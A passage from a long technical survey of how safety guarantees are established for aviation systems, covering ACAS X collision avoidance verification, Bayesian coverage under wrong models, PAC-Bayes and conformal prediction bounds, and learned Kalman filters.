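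Pilots can also behave differently from the model. Designers optimised earlier collision avoidance logic for a pilot who responds to every alert in a fixed way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that deviations from this behaviour in flight can degrade safety. Modelling response times as random is more realistic, but it requires estimating another probability.

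ACAS X also adds penalties in flight, for example to prevent descend advisories near the ground. These additions are sensible, but the optimality proof for the table doesn't cover them.

### Probabilistic model checking

Once the table is fixed, the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain. Engineers can then use probabilistic model checking, which Evangelidis and Parker applied to Kalman filter code with the program PRISM. This method calculates the probability of a near collision over every path that leads to one. It assigns probability 1 to the near-collision states and works backwards, averaging over the next states at each step.

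Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's original grid had 4.8 million states, and their finest uniform grid had 536 million. PRISM could not analyse even a simplified version, so they wrote their own software. The calculation for each second needs only the results for the previous second, which cut memory use to 2.5%.

From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. If the pilot always responded at once, it was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times smaller. Late responses therefore cause nearly all the near collisions in this model. With a 1/6 chance of responding each second, 6.5% of pilots have still not responded after 15 seconds. With a 1/7 chance, 9.9% would not have.

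The method also produced examples of failures. In one, the intruder climbed, then began to descend just as the system advised the other aircraft to descend. In another, the system advised a climb, cancelled it, and soon afterwards advised a descent. The cost function penalised an immediate reversal but not one that followed a pause.

Model checking gives exact results only for the discretised chain, and those results changed considerably with the choice of grid. The table shows near collisions per 10,000 encounters in which the aircraft start on or near a collision course.

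| Method | Original advisories | Advisories from a grid twice as fine, with new costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking at twice the original resolution | 4.85 | 4.19 |
| Model checking at 5 times the resolution in climb rates and 10 times in altitude | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| Simulation without a grid | 2.48–2.58 | 2.06–2.16 |

The coarser calculations overestimated the risk here, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou caution that they are not guaranteed to do so. The original grid spaced altitudes 100 ft apart, which is also the vertical limit that defines a near collision. Using finer spacing for altitude improved the advisories much more than using finer spacing for climb rate.

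All these figures depend on the assumption that the intruder's climb rate follows a random walk, which Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer call implausible in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). A real pilot who starts to level off usually continues to do so.

### How errors in the transition probabilities add up

Suppose the true transition probabilities differ slightly from the estimated ones. Let e be the largest total-variation distance, over all states, between the true and estimated distributions of the next state. A coupling argument like the one in the previous section then bounds how much this difference can change the probability of any event.

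Suppose the true and estimated chains start in the same state and use the same table of advisories. While they are in the same state, we can coordinate their random moves so that they stay together on the next step with probability at least 1 − e. The probability that they separate within T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, which is no more than Te. If they stay together for all T steps, a collision happens in both or in neither, so the two models' probabilities of a collision, or of any other event over those steps, differ by at most Te.

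For 40 steps and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.04. This is about 80 to 190 times the near-collision probabilities in the table above and about 1.7 million times the 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ for a prompt pilot. Guaranteeing an error below 10⁻⁷ would require e below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

A better proof would not help much, because the estimated chain can miss a real risk. If the true chain has a 0.001 chance per second of jumping straight to a collision and the estimated chain has a zero chance of that jump, the estimated collision risk is zero, but the true risk over 40 seconds is 3.9%.

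Even e = 0.001 takes a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, knowing one transition probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.8 million

independent visits to that state. Ignoring time, the early ACAS X model has about 120,000 states. Visiting each of them 1.8 million times, at one visit per second, would take 62 million hours of encounters. The European radar record contains 12 million flight hours, and aircraft spend little of that time close to one another.

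Designers avoid this problem by assuming that every state shares the same distribution of random accelerations. If that distribution is Gaussian and its standard deviation is wrong by 0.2%, then e = 0.001. Estimating the standard deviation that accurately would take about 450,000 independent samples, or 125 hours at one per second. This assumes that the Gaussian random walk is the correct model. If it isn't, more data cannot reduce the error that the wrong model causes.

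Relative errors give a more useful bound for rare events. If no true transition probability exceeds its estimate by more than 1%, no path of 40 steps can be more than 1.01⁴⁰, or about 1.49, times as likely as estimated. If the calculated risk is 10⁻⁷, the true risk is then at most 1.49 × 10⁻⁷. However, estimating a one-in-a-million transition probability to within 1% takes about 38 billion visits to the state the transition leaves. The bound also fails if the model wrongly gives a transition zero probability.

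### Interval and robust models

An interval Markov model carries estimation error through the calculation by giving each transition probability a range instead of a single value. At each backward step, the computer assigns as much probability as the ranges allow to the worst next state, then to the second worst, and so on until the total is one. This gives an upper bound on the risk, provided every range contains the true value. A robust Markov decision process uses the same method to choose each advisory, taking the one with the lowest worst-case expected cost.

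Suppose a near collision requires three unlikely moves in a row, each with an estimated probability of 0.01 that could be as low as 0.009 or as high as 0.011. The estimated risk is 10⁻⁶, and the worst case is 0.011³, or 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The general bound, with T = 3 and e = 0.001, allows an increase of 0.003.

The improvement depends on ruling out a direct jump from a safe state to a collision. If no such jump occurs in 1.8 million visits, its probability could still be as high as 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, which is more than the whole estimated risk. Designers have to rule it out on physical grounds, for example because an airliner cannot change altitude by 1,000 ft in one second.

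The ranges must also all contain their true values at once. Of 120,000 separate 95% ranges, about 6,000 would miss on average. Being 95% confident that none misses takes about four times as many visits to each state.

These calculations normally treat the uncertainty in each state as independent, so the worst case can combine different values in different states. This makes the step-by-step calculation possible, but it can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose an intruder climbs with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6 at each step and otherwise descends, and that a collision requires ten climbs alternating with ten descents. If p is the same throughout, the collision probability is at most (0.5 × 0.5)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If p can vary between steps, the worst case has p = 0.6 at each climb and p = 0.4 at each descent. Each required move then has probability 0.6, and the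 collision probability is (0.6 × 0.6)¹⁰, which is 38 times larger.

A robust system built on such a bound would probably alert pilots too often. But the bound still holds if the intruder's behaviour depends on its past, as long as the probability of each next move stays within its range. Keeping p the same everywhere would give a tighter bound, but finding the exact worst case with shared parameters is NP-hard in general.

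### Proofs without probabilities

A different approach is to prove that an advisory works for every motion within stated limits. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues combined continuous equations of motion with the discrete advisories. For each advisory, they derived a safe region of relative positions and speeds, then used a theorem prover to show that following the advisory from inside that region cannot lead to a near collision.

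The proof assumes perfectly known positions, no turns, and an intruder that holds a constant speed and climb rate. The pilot receiving the advisory may delay up to a stated limit, and must then accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity or more until reaching the advised climb rate. These conditions are strict, but the proof doesn't depend on any estimate of how likely a manoeuvre is.

The researchers then compared the safe regions with the ACAS X table of July 2014. Of 4,461,600 head-on states, 44,306, or 1.0%, failed the safety condition. In 11,524 of those, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to work. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

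*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) extended the check to the next version, covering 648.6 billion combinations of table entries. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3% of the combinations (15.2 billion) were counterexamples, meaning that a better advisory existed. The remaining 97.7% includes states in which no advisory could help, so not all of it was proved safe.

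In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. They will meet horizontally in 22 seconds. If neither reacts, the climbing aircraft will pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder. The table's advisory is to stop climbing, which would leave them only 67 ft apart vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time to the horizontal meeting, the single number that replaces all the horizontal motion. The developers began improving that part of the system.

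The 2.3% figure gives every table entry equal weight, however rarely the situation occurs, and ACAS X would correct many of the bad advisories a few seconds later, so the figure is not a collision probability. The check also omits the costs added in flight and the states between grid points, where interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) adapted the proofs to advisories that change during an encounter. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a game against an intruder that can also manoeuvre, and proved conditions under which the aircraft always has some way to avoid a collision. The system must still issue an advisory that avoids the collision.

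### Simulations and flight tests

Simulations can include sensor noise, pilots who respond late and manoeuvring intruders together. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared TCAS with ACAS Xa, the ACAS X version for airliners, using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The safety benefit was 16–24% greater with ACAS Xa when pilots followed the advisories, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer climb, descend and similar advisories.

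TCAS still did better in some cases. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft it was slightly more effective when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. It also issued an advisory in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL found that the aircraft converged very slowly in the encounters without advisories, and that the lack of an advisory did not reduce safety in the simulations.

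The 30 billion hours came from a model fitted to only 12 million hours of data. A behaviour that occurs once in 4 million flight hours has a 5% chance of being absent from those data, and if it is absent, running the model for longer would not add it. Comparing two systems on the same encounters probably cancels some of the model's errors, which makes the relative improvement more credible than an absolute collision rate. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the system in service for risks missing from the simulated encounters.

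Other simulations searched for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to find likely failures in ACAS X prototypes. This method finds failures efficiently, but it doesn't bound the probability of the ones it misses.

The ACAS Xa team used flight tests to check whether the simulations resembled reality. According to Katz and colleagues, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns and used the results to correct both the simulator and the system. The tests were far too few to measure collision risk, which was not their purpose. Nine months of airline-style operation then revealed problems in the traffic alerts and the tracker that needed further changes.

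### From the evidence to an accepted standard

The design team regularly reported its safety and alerting results to committees of RTCA and EUROCAE, the US and European standards organisations. Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers took part, and other groups often evaluated the system independently. Tuning alone took 15 months, as the team alternated between running simulations and changing the advisory logic. RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the standard specifies the logic as computer code.

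EUROCONTROL's 2022 report found the revised system acceptable for European operations. The European Union (2025) then allowed large turbine aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS. FlightGlobal reported that the rule would take effect on 10 March 2025. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) notes that versions for other kinds of aircraft did not yet have European approval.

In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, from the aviation news site AVweb, describes the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no instructions to climb or descend, because it suppresses them at low altitude. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. Investigators said ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft, could have significantly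 reduced the risk. In 2026 the NTSB recommended requiring ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in the controlled airspace around the busiest US airports, once the system's standard is published.

Collision counts will take a long time to show whether ACAS Xa delivers the predicted safety improvement. Katz and colleagues put the recent rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or nearly nine years of worldwide jet traffic. Alerts provide evidence much sooner, because both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every advisory to climb, descend or limit a climb rate. Combined with radar tracks, these broadcasts can show whether alerts have really fallen by 60% and how quickly pilots respond. In the model-checking study, pilot response time made a 30,000-fold difference to the risk.

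## When does a Bayesian probability match a real error rate?

A Bayesian probability matches a real error rate if the model and prior are both right, but only on average over the cases the prior describes. With enough data, the prior stops mattering in most models with a few parameters. A wrong model is more serious, because it can produce "95%" intervals that miss the true value most of the time, however much data there is. PAC-Bayes bounds and conformal prediction limit the error rate without assuming a correct model, but a limit of one in ten million requires at least ten million suitable test cases.

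### Probabilities inside a model

ACAS X weights the costs in its table by the tracker's posterior probabilities. When the tracker gives a 70% probability that an intruder is above, the intruder must actually be above in about 70% of such cases for the calculation to be sound. Bayes' rule guarantees this for encounters drawn from the tracker's own model, but a certifier needs it to hold for encounters in real airspace.

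Even if the model is correct, a Bayesian interval is guaranteed to contain the true value at its stated rate only on average. Suppose that altimeters leave the factory with fixed biases whose standard deviation is 1 m, and an engineer estimates one unit's bias from a single test reading whose error also has a standard deviation of 1 m. Bayes' rule gives a 95% interval of half the reading plus or minus 1.39 m. Over the whole production run, 95% of these intervals contain the true bias. The figure is 99.4% for units with no bias but 41% for units with a bias of 3 m, so the 95% figure is wrong for an aircraft carrying a unit with a 3 m bias.

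### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

More data reduce the influence of the prior. According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, after n independent observations the posterior for a parameter θ is approximately

Gaussian with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(n I)

Here θ̂ is the value of θ that makes the data most probable, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how much information one observation carries about θ. The total-variation distance between the posterior and this Gaussian goes to zero as n grows. Over repeated experiments, θ̂ scatters around the true value with the same variance as this Gaussian. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true value in about 95% of experiments, whatever the true value is.

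The classical version has four main conditions:

- The model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and some setting of them is true.
- The true setting is not at the edge of the permitted range, and the prior density around it is continuous and positive.
- The likelihood varies smoothly with the parameters, and the Fisher information is not zero in any direction.
- Enough data can distinguish the true setting from distant ones.

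*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) removes the technical smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood and log-prior are both concave.

Suppose a sensor degrades 1,000 times in 100,000 hours. One engineer starts with a uniform prior on the hourly probability of degradation, and another starts with a prior worth 40 hours of data and centred on 5%. Their posterior means are 1.0010% and 1.0016%, and both posteriors have a standard deviation of about 0.03%, so the difference between their priors no longer matters.

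If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, however, 100,000 hours will almost certainly contain no event. The posterior is then far from Gaussian and still depends heavily on the prior (a later section covers inference from failure-free operation). The theorem also does little to support claims about tails, because a small total-variation error can still be far larger than 10⁻⁷. *Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) derives explicit bounds on the approximation error for finite samples, but those bounds would have to fall below 10⁻⁷ to support such a claim.

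### The closest wrong model

Berk showed in 1966 that when no parameter setting matches the real distribution, the posterior generally settles on the setting with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. The posterior becomes just as narrow around this closest wrong model as it would around the true one.

Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to this case in 2012. *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, gives their result: the posterior still approaches a Gaussian in total variation. For one parameter and independent data, the reported and actual variances are

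reported: 1/(n V)

actual: D/(n V²)

where V is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak, and D is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope for a single observation. In a correct model, D and V both equal the Fisher information and the two variances agree. Otherwise the posterior interval can have the wrong coverage. If a model assumes a sensor variance of 1 when it is really 4, then V = 1 and D = 4, so the 95% interval for an average is half as wide as it should be and has 67% coverage.

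*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists the conditions that Kleijn and van der Vaart require. The main ones are that the log-likelihood becomes approximately quadratic near the model closest to the truth and that the posterior concentrates there at the matching rate. The conditions don't limit how far that model may be from the truth.

The closest model can be accurate for ordinary errors but very inaccurate for rare ones. The range error from the section on navigation integrity has a standard deviation of 1 m 99% of the time and 3 m the other 1%. If an engineer fits a single Gaussian to an unlimited number of these errors, the posterior settles on a standard deviation of 1.04 m. The fitted 95% interval contains 95.4% of the errors. But the fitted model gives errors beyond 5.54 m a probability of 10⁻⁷, while the real probability is 6.5 ×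 10⁻⁴, or 6,500 times as high.

### One hundred correlated readings

Ignoring dependence between readings is an easy mistake with a large effect. Suppose an engineer averages 100 readings, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, and treats them as independent. With a flat prior, the 95% posterior interval for the mean is the average plus or minus 0.196 m.

If successive readings really have a correlation of 0.9, which decays geometrically over longer gaps, the variance of the average is

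(1/100) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/100) 0.9ᵏ] = 17.2/100

with the sum running from k = 1 to 99. The 100 readings are worth about six independent ones. The average has a standard deviation of 0.415 m instead of 0.1 m, so the interval reaches only 0.47 standard deviations either side and contains the true mean 36% of the time. A limit set at a nominal probability of 10⁻⁷ would fail about one time in five.

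Collecting more readings narrows the interval, but its coverage falls towards 35%. The average converges to the right value, so the posterior concentrates there, but its interval is much too narrow at every sample size. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) gives conditions that also apply to dependent observations.

The innovation tests described earlier would easily detect a correlation this strong, but including the correlation in the model with a slightly wrong value only partly restores coverage. If the model assumes 0.9 and the true correlation is 0.95, coverage over a long record is 83%.

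### Inconsistency with a flexible prior

One response to wrong models is to use a prior so broad that it excludes nothing. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true distribution as long as the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that convergence can fail under such a prior when the outcomes are continuous.

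They studied readings equal to an unknown location plus an error, where the shape of the symmetric error distribution is also unknown. Their prior for the shape was a Dirichlet process, a standard choice that gives some weight to the neighbourhood of every distribution. They centred it on the Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed bell curve. If no two readings are equal, the posterior for the location behaves almost as though the errors followed the Cauchy distribution.

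Suppose the true location is zero, but every error is within a few centimetres of either +5 m or −5 m, with equal probability. If the estimator models the errors with a Cauchy curve 1 m wide, the likelihood has one peak near +4.9 m and another near −4.9 m. The posterior concentrates on whichever side has had more readings so far. That side keeps changing, as the lead does between heads and tails in a long series of coin tosses, so the estimate switches between two wrong answers forever. The problem would be obvious from a histogram of the readings, but not from the width of the posterior.

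### The brittleness argument

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, made a broader criticism. They considered engineers who specify only finitely many features of a prior, such as some averages. Under mild conditions, if the data are precise enough, some priors with those features give a posterior value near one end of the possible range, and others give one near the opposite end. They found that tiny changes to the model can cause the same problem.

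For example, a sensor might be healthy with probability 0.999 and degraded otherwise. Its error has a standard deviation of 1 m if it is healthy and 4 m if it is degraded. A test gives an error of 0.000 m, recorded to the nearest millimetre. The probability of that record is about 0.0004 for a healthy sensor and 0.0001 for a degraded one, so the posterior probability of degradation is 0.025%.

If we change the healthy model so that it never produces that one record, and spread its 0.0004 probability over the other values, the posterior probability of degradation becomes 100%. The two versions of the healthy model differ by only 0.0004 in total variation, far too little for any ordinary test to detect. Recording to the nearest micrometre would make the necessary change a thousand times smaller.

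Critics reply that this change is absurd, because someone has to know the data first and then remove exactly the value that occurred, and no sensible physical model excludes a value in this way. The theorem describes the worst case in an enormous class of priors or models, but doesn't show that the priors engineers use behave this way. A companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), concedes that the problem applies more generally and does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

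The critics are right about the example, but their reply depends on the model's densities being accurate everywhere, not just close overall. If every density is within 1% of the truth, one reading can distort the posterior odds by at most about 2%. More readings allow more learning but also let this distortion compound, so after 100 independent readings the odds can be off by a factor of up to 7.4.

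### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error rate of a learned rule without assuming that the prior or the model is true. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose that engineers train a fault detector on n independent cases and count an error whenever it gives the wrong answer. They choose a prior distribution π over possible detectors before seeing the data, and any other distribution ρ afterwards. A standard version of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

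kl(r ‖ R) ≤ [KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

Here r is the average error rate on the n cases for detectors drawn from ρ, and R is their true average error rate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and kl is that divergence for two events of probability r and R. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes that many published bounds can be derived from an earlier bound of this form by Seeger.

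The prior affects only the tightness of the bound. A poor prior makes KL(ρ ‖ π) large and the bound loose, but still valid.

The best possible result is no errors at all, with ρ equal to π. Then r and the divergence are both zero, and the left side is −ln(1 − R), which is slightly more than R. For a million cases and 99.9% confidence, the bound is

R ≤ ln(2 × 1,000/0.001) / 1,000,000 = 1.45 × 10⁻⁵

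or about 1.5 in 100,000. This is 145 times a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷, and reaching 10⁻⁷ would take about 170 million error-free cases. Setting ρ equal to π also means that the detector has learned nothing from the data. If training instead selects one detector from a million equally weighted candidates, the divergence is 13.8 and the bound nearly doubles, to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

Flight data are rarely independent. Karagulyan and Alquier (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, proved a bound for cases that follow a stationary Markov chain. For errors scored 0 or 1, it is

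R ≤ r + 2λ[1 + 1/(nγ)]/(n − 10λ) + [KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(1/δ)]/(λγ)

where γ is the pseudo-spectral gap, described in the section on convergence, and λ is a number below n/10 that the engineer fixes in advance. A slow chain has a small γ and therefore a loose bound. For the sensor chain that degrades with probability 0.01 and recovers with probability 0.02, γ is 0.059. With a million error-free hours, no divergence and the best λ, the bound is 3.2%. Even for independent data, where γ is 1, it is 0.75%, far looser than the 1.5 in 100,000 above.

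Earlier bounds for dependent data required assuming a value for a constant such as γ. If an engineer assumes that γ is at least 0.1 and it is really 0.05, the guarantee is invalid. Karagulyan and Alquier instead estimate γ from the same data, which works without strong assumptions when the chain has finitely many states. In their simulations, their bound was essentially as tight as one using the true γ. Very rare states make the estimate unreliable, as they do for the mixing-time estimates in the section on convergence.

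### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. The engineer runs an estimator on n calibration cases with known answers, gives each case a score such as the absolute error, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate α, the limit is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th score.

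If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling all 100 cases would not change their joint distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score is therefore at most 5%. This holds for any error distribution and any estimator, although a bad estimator will get a wide limit.

The position (n + 1)(1 − α) must not exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A miss rate of 10⁻⁷ therefore requires at least 9,999,999 calibration cases, each with an accurate reference for the true answer. With exactly that many, the limit is the largest error among them, and with fewer the method can only return an infinite limit.

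The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. For about 5% of sets of this size, the resulting limit would have a true miss rate above three in ten million.

The error rate is also an average over flight conditions. Suppose 95% of flights are in calm air and miss 1% of the time, while the other 5% are in storms and miss 81% of the time. The overall rate is 5%. Aviation needs a rate of 10⁻⁷, and a condition that occurs on one flight in 10,000 could account for all of that with a miss rate of one in 1,000. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every condition without assumptions about the distribution. Engineers can calibrate separately for a few named conditions, but each would need its own ten million cases.

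### Dependent data and Kalman filters

Successive readings from one flight are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would destroy their correlation. Conformal limits often work on such data anyway, and *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) explains why. It bounds the loss of coverage using a "switch coefficient", which measures how much the distribution of a series changes when two of its segments are swapped with a gap left between them. If dependence on past readings lasts t steps, the loss is on the scale of t/n, whereas an earlier analysis gave √(t/n). With t = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 1% instead of 10%, ignoring constant factors.

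*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) likewise concludes that the deviations are "very mild" for stationary, weakly dependent series. They are small compared with a 5% miss rate, but getting t/n below 10⁻⁷ with a memory of 100 steps would take about a billion readings.

Other bounds are much looser. The main term of the one in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score* is

16 (M/2)^(1/3) (ln T)^(2/3) / T^(1/3)

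where T is the number of readings and M is a constant that describes their dependence. With M = 2 and a million readings, this is 0.92, so the coverage could be almost anything.

*Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) bounds the loss of coverage without the usual "mixing" assumptions about how fast a series' dependence on its past fades, which are hard to verify and fail for some simple series. It also studies the coverage that a user observes. In 100 independent cases with 95% coverage, the observed figure has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Dependence changes that spread, and very strong dependence can make the distribution non-Gaussian, so an operator who sees 90% coverage on dependent data cannot use the formula for independent cases to decide whether something is wrong.

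Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, avoid the problem by treating each whole trajectory as one case, so readings within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way. Their simplest method keeps the shape of the filter's error region and rescales it, using the NEES as the score. Another trains a neural network to turn the filter's estimate and covariance into a better-shaped region, then calibrates that region. They tested both methods in simulation with a permitted miss rate of 5%. In the table, a size of 1 is the average size of the filter's original region.

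| Simulated problem | Misses, original region | Misses, rescaled region | Size, rescaled | Size, learned shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and Gaussian, one component | 5.0% | 4.9% | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Nonlinear, one component | 15.8% | 5.0% | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| The same with a wrong motion model | 90.8% | 4.9% | 3.13 | 1.30 |
| Pendulum, extended filter | 14.1% | 4.6% | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| Pendulum, unscented filter | 62.1% | 5.1% | 3.17 | 2.59 |
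| Chaotic system, three components | 41.5% | 4.2% | 7.27 | 2.07 |

Calibration corrected the miss rate even where the filter's own region missed the true value 90% of the time. A third method uses a mixture of Gaussians and can return several separate regions, which would suit the aircraft that might be 300 m to either side of its beacon.

The same work also bounds the chance of a miss anywhere along a trajectory, by scoring each trajectory on its worst moment. For an approach with 150 estimates and a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷, this requires about ten million calibration approaches. Dividing the risk equally among the 150 moments would require 1.5 billion. Both methods require knowing the true state throughout every calibration approach, and the flight must last no longer than the calibration trajectories. The guarantee no longer holds if operating conditions change.

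### NASA's confidence measure for a learning controller

NASA tried to use Bayesian error bars on a flight controller that learns during flight. The controller, built for a modified F-15, compares the aircraft's response with the desired one. If damage makes the two differ, a neural network learns a correction.

Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes software that puts a 95% band around this correction. The software uses the training history to calculate a posterior distribution for the network's internal weights, and from that the variance of the network's output. To turn the variance into a band, it assumes the errors follow a normal distribution.

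In simulations of an undamaged aircraft, the band widened a little after a pilot command and narrowed again as the network adapted. It became much wider when a control surface jammed, and in a case close to the limit of stability, the correction itself oscillated strongly. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated the failure of a canard, a small control surface ahead of the wing, at 20,000 feet. The band widened sharply after the failure and was much narrower by the time of later pilot commands.

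This makes it a plausible warning signal. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, suggest using it to start and stop the network's learning. They also suggest something much stronger, that a modified version could guarantee the network's maximum error for certification. But a posterior variance does not set a maximum error, and the true value falls outside even a correct 95% band one time in 20. A handful of simulated failures cannot establish that the band achieves 95%, let alone the rate below 10⁻⁹ that Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, says certifiers often want.

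Jacklin and colleagues also point out that the tool cannot distinguish a local learning solution from the global one. These networks often have more adjustable weights than the aircraft has degrees of freedom, so several quite different settings of the weights can each outperform all similar settings. A narrow band shows that the network has settled on one of them, but another might control the damaged aircraft better. Conformal calibration could check the band against thousands of simulated failures, but its guarantee would apply to a real failure only if the real damage were exchangeable with the simulated damage.

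## What remains guaranteed when the model or the filter is learned?

The error of a linear model fitted to data provably shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, as long as the real system is linear and doesn't change. This also bounds the average error of a Kalman filter built on the model, but the bound contains constants that depend on the unknown system. If a neural network computes the filter's gain, a suitable design keeps the reported covariance mathematically valid, though it may still be far too small. A system that learns in flight can follow its commands closely without ever finding the right parameters.

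### Linear models fitted to data

Take a single quantity that an engineer can measure exactly and that follows

x(next) = a x + w

where w is Gaussian with variance 1 and a is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Least squares picks the value of a that best predicts each reading from the one before. After a large number of readings T, the error of this estimate is approximately Gaussian with variance (1 − a²)/T. If a is 0.9, about 7,300 readings keep the error below 0.01 with 95% probability, and 54,000 do so in all but one case in ten million. Conformal prediction needed ten million cases to reach the same probability. The saving comes from assuming a linear model with Gaussian noise.

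The Gaussian approximation is only a rule of thumb for a finite record. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, give a finite-sample version. The error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

T ≥ c′ ln(1/δ) and T ≥ c (1 − a²) ln(1/δ) / ε²

The first condition is a burn-in time, before which the theorem gives no useful bound. The constants c and c′ are the same for every system of this kind, but they are typically much larger than the Gaussian approximation gives. The theorem also depends on a, which is unknown. In this simple case, engineers can replace 1 − a² with its largest possible value, 1, which means collecting about five times as much data as a system with a = 0.9 needs.

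The formula also implies that the error in estimating a is smaller for slower systems. With 1,000 readings, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.014 if a is 0.9 and 0.0045 if a is 0.99. But a filter designer may care more about the time constant, and for the slower system, an error of one standard deviation in a gives an estimated time constant of either 69 or 180 steps, depending on the direction of the error.

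### A Kalman filter built on the fitted model

Usually the state is hidden and engineers have only the sensor outputs. Tsiamis and Pappas (2019), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification*, proved the first finite-sample bounds for learning F, H and the Kalman gain from a single record of these outputs, without any control inputs. Their method uses least squares to predict a block of future outputs from a block of past ones, then factors the resulting matrix to recover the model. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N outputs. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a known number of state components, a system that doesn't grow exponentially, and a filter that has already reached steady state. It also requires the observability and controllability conditions from the section on correct models.

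Outputs alone can't determine the units of the state. Suppose an angle-of-attack vane with an unknown scale factor reads 4. The angle could be 4° with a scale factor of 1, or 2° with a scale factor of 2, and both models predict the same future readings. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery of the model only up to a change of coordinates. Physics removes much of this ambiguity for position and velocity, but an unknown sensor scale can reintroduce it.

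Tsiamis, Matni and Pappas (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Kalman Filtering for Unknown Systems*, then bounded the error of a filter that uses the learned model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square gap between its predictions and those of the ideal Kalman filter is at most about

C √(ln(1/δ)/N) / [(1 − r_f)(1 − r_s)]

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here r_f is the factor by which old errors shrink at each step in the ideal filter, r_s is the corresponding factor for the system's own motion, and C measures how hard the system is to identify. For the random-walk filter from the earlier sections, r_f is 0.382 but r_s is 1, so the bound is infinite. An aircraft's position has the same problem. Even if r_s were 0.999, the denominator would multiply the bound by about 1,600. The researchers suspect that part of this comes from learning the model first and designing the filter afterwards,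 and they leave open whether another method would avoid it.

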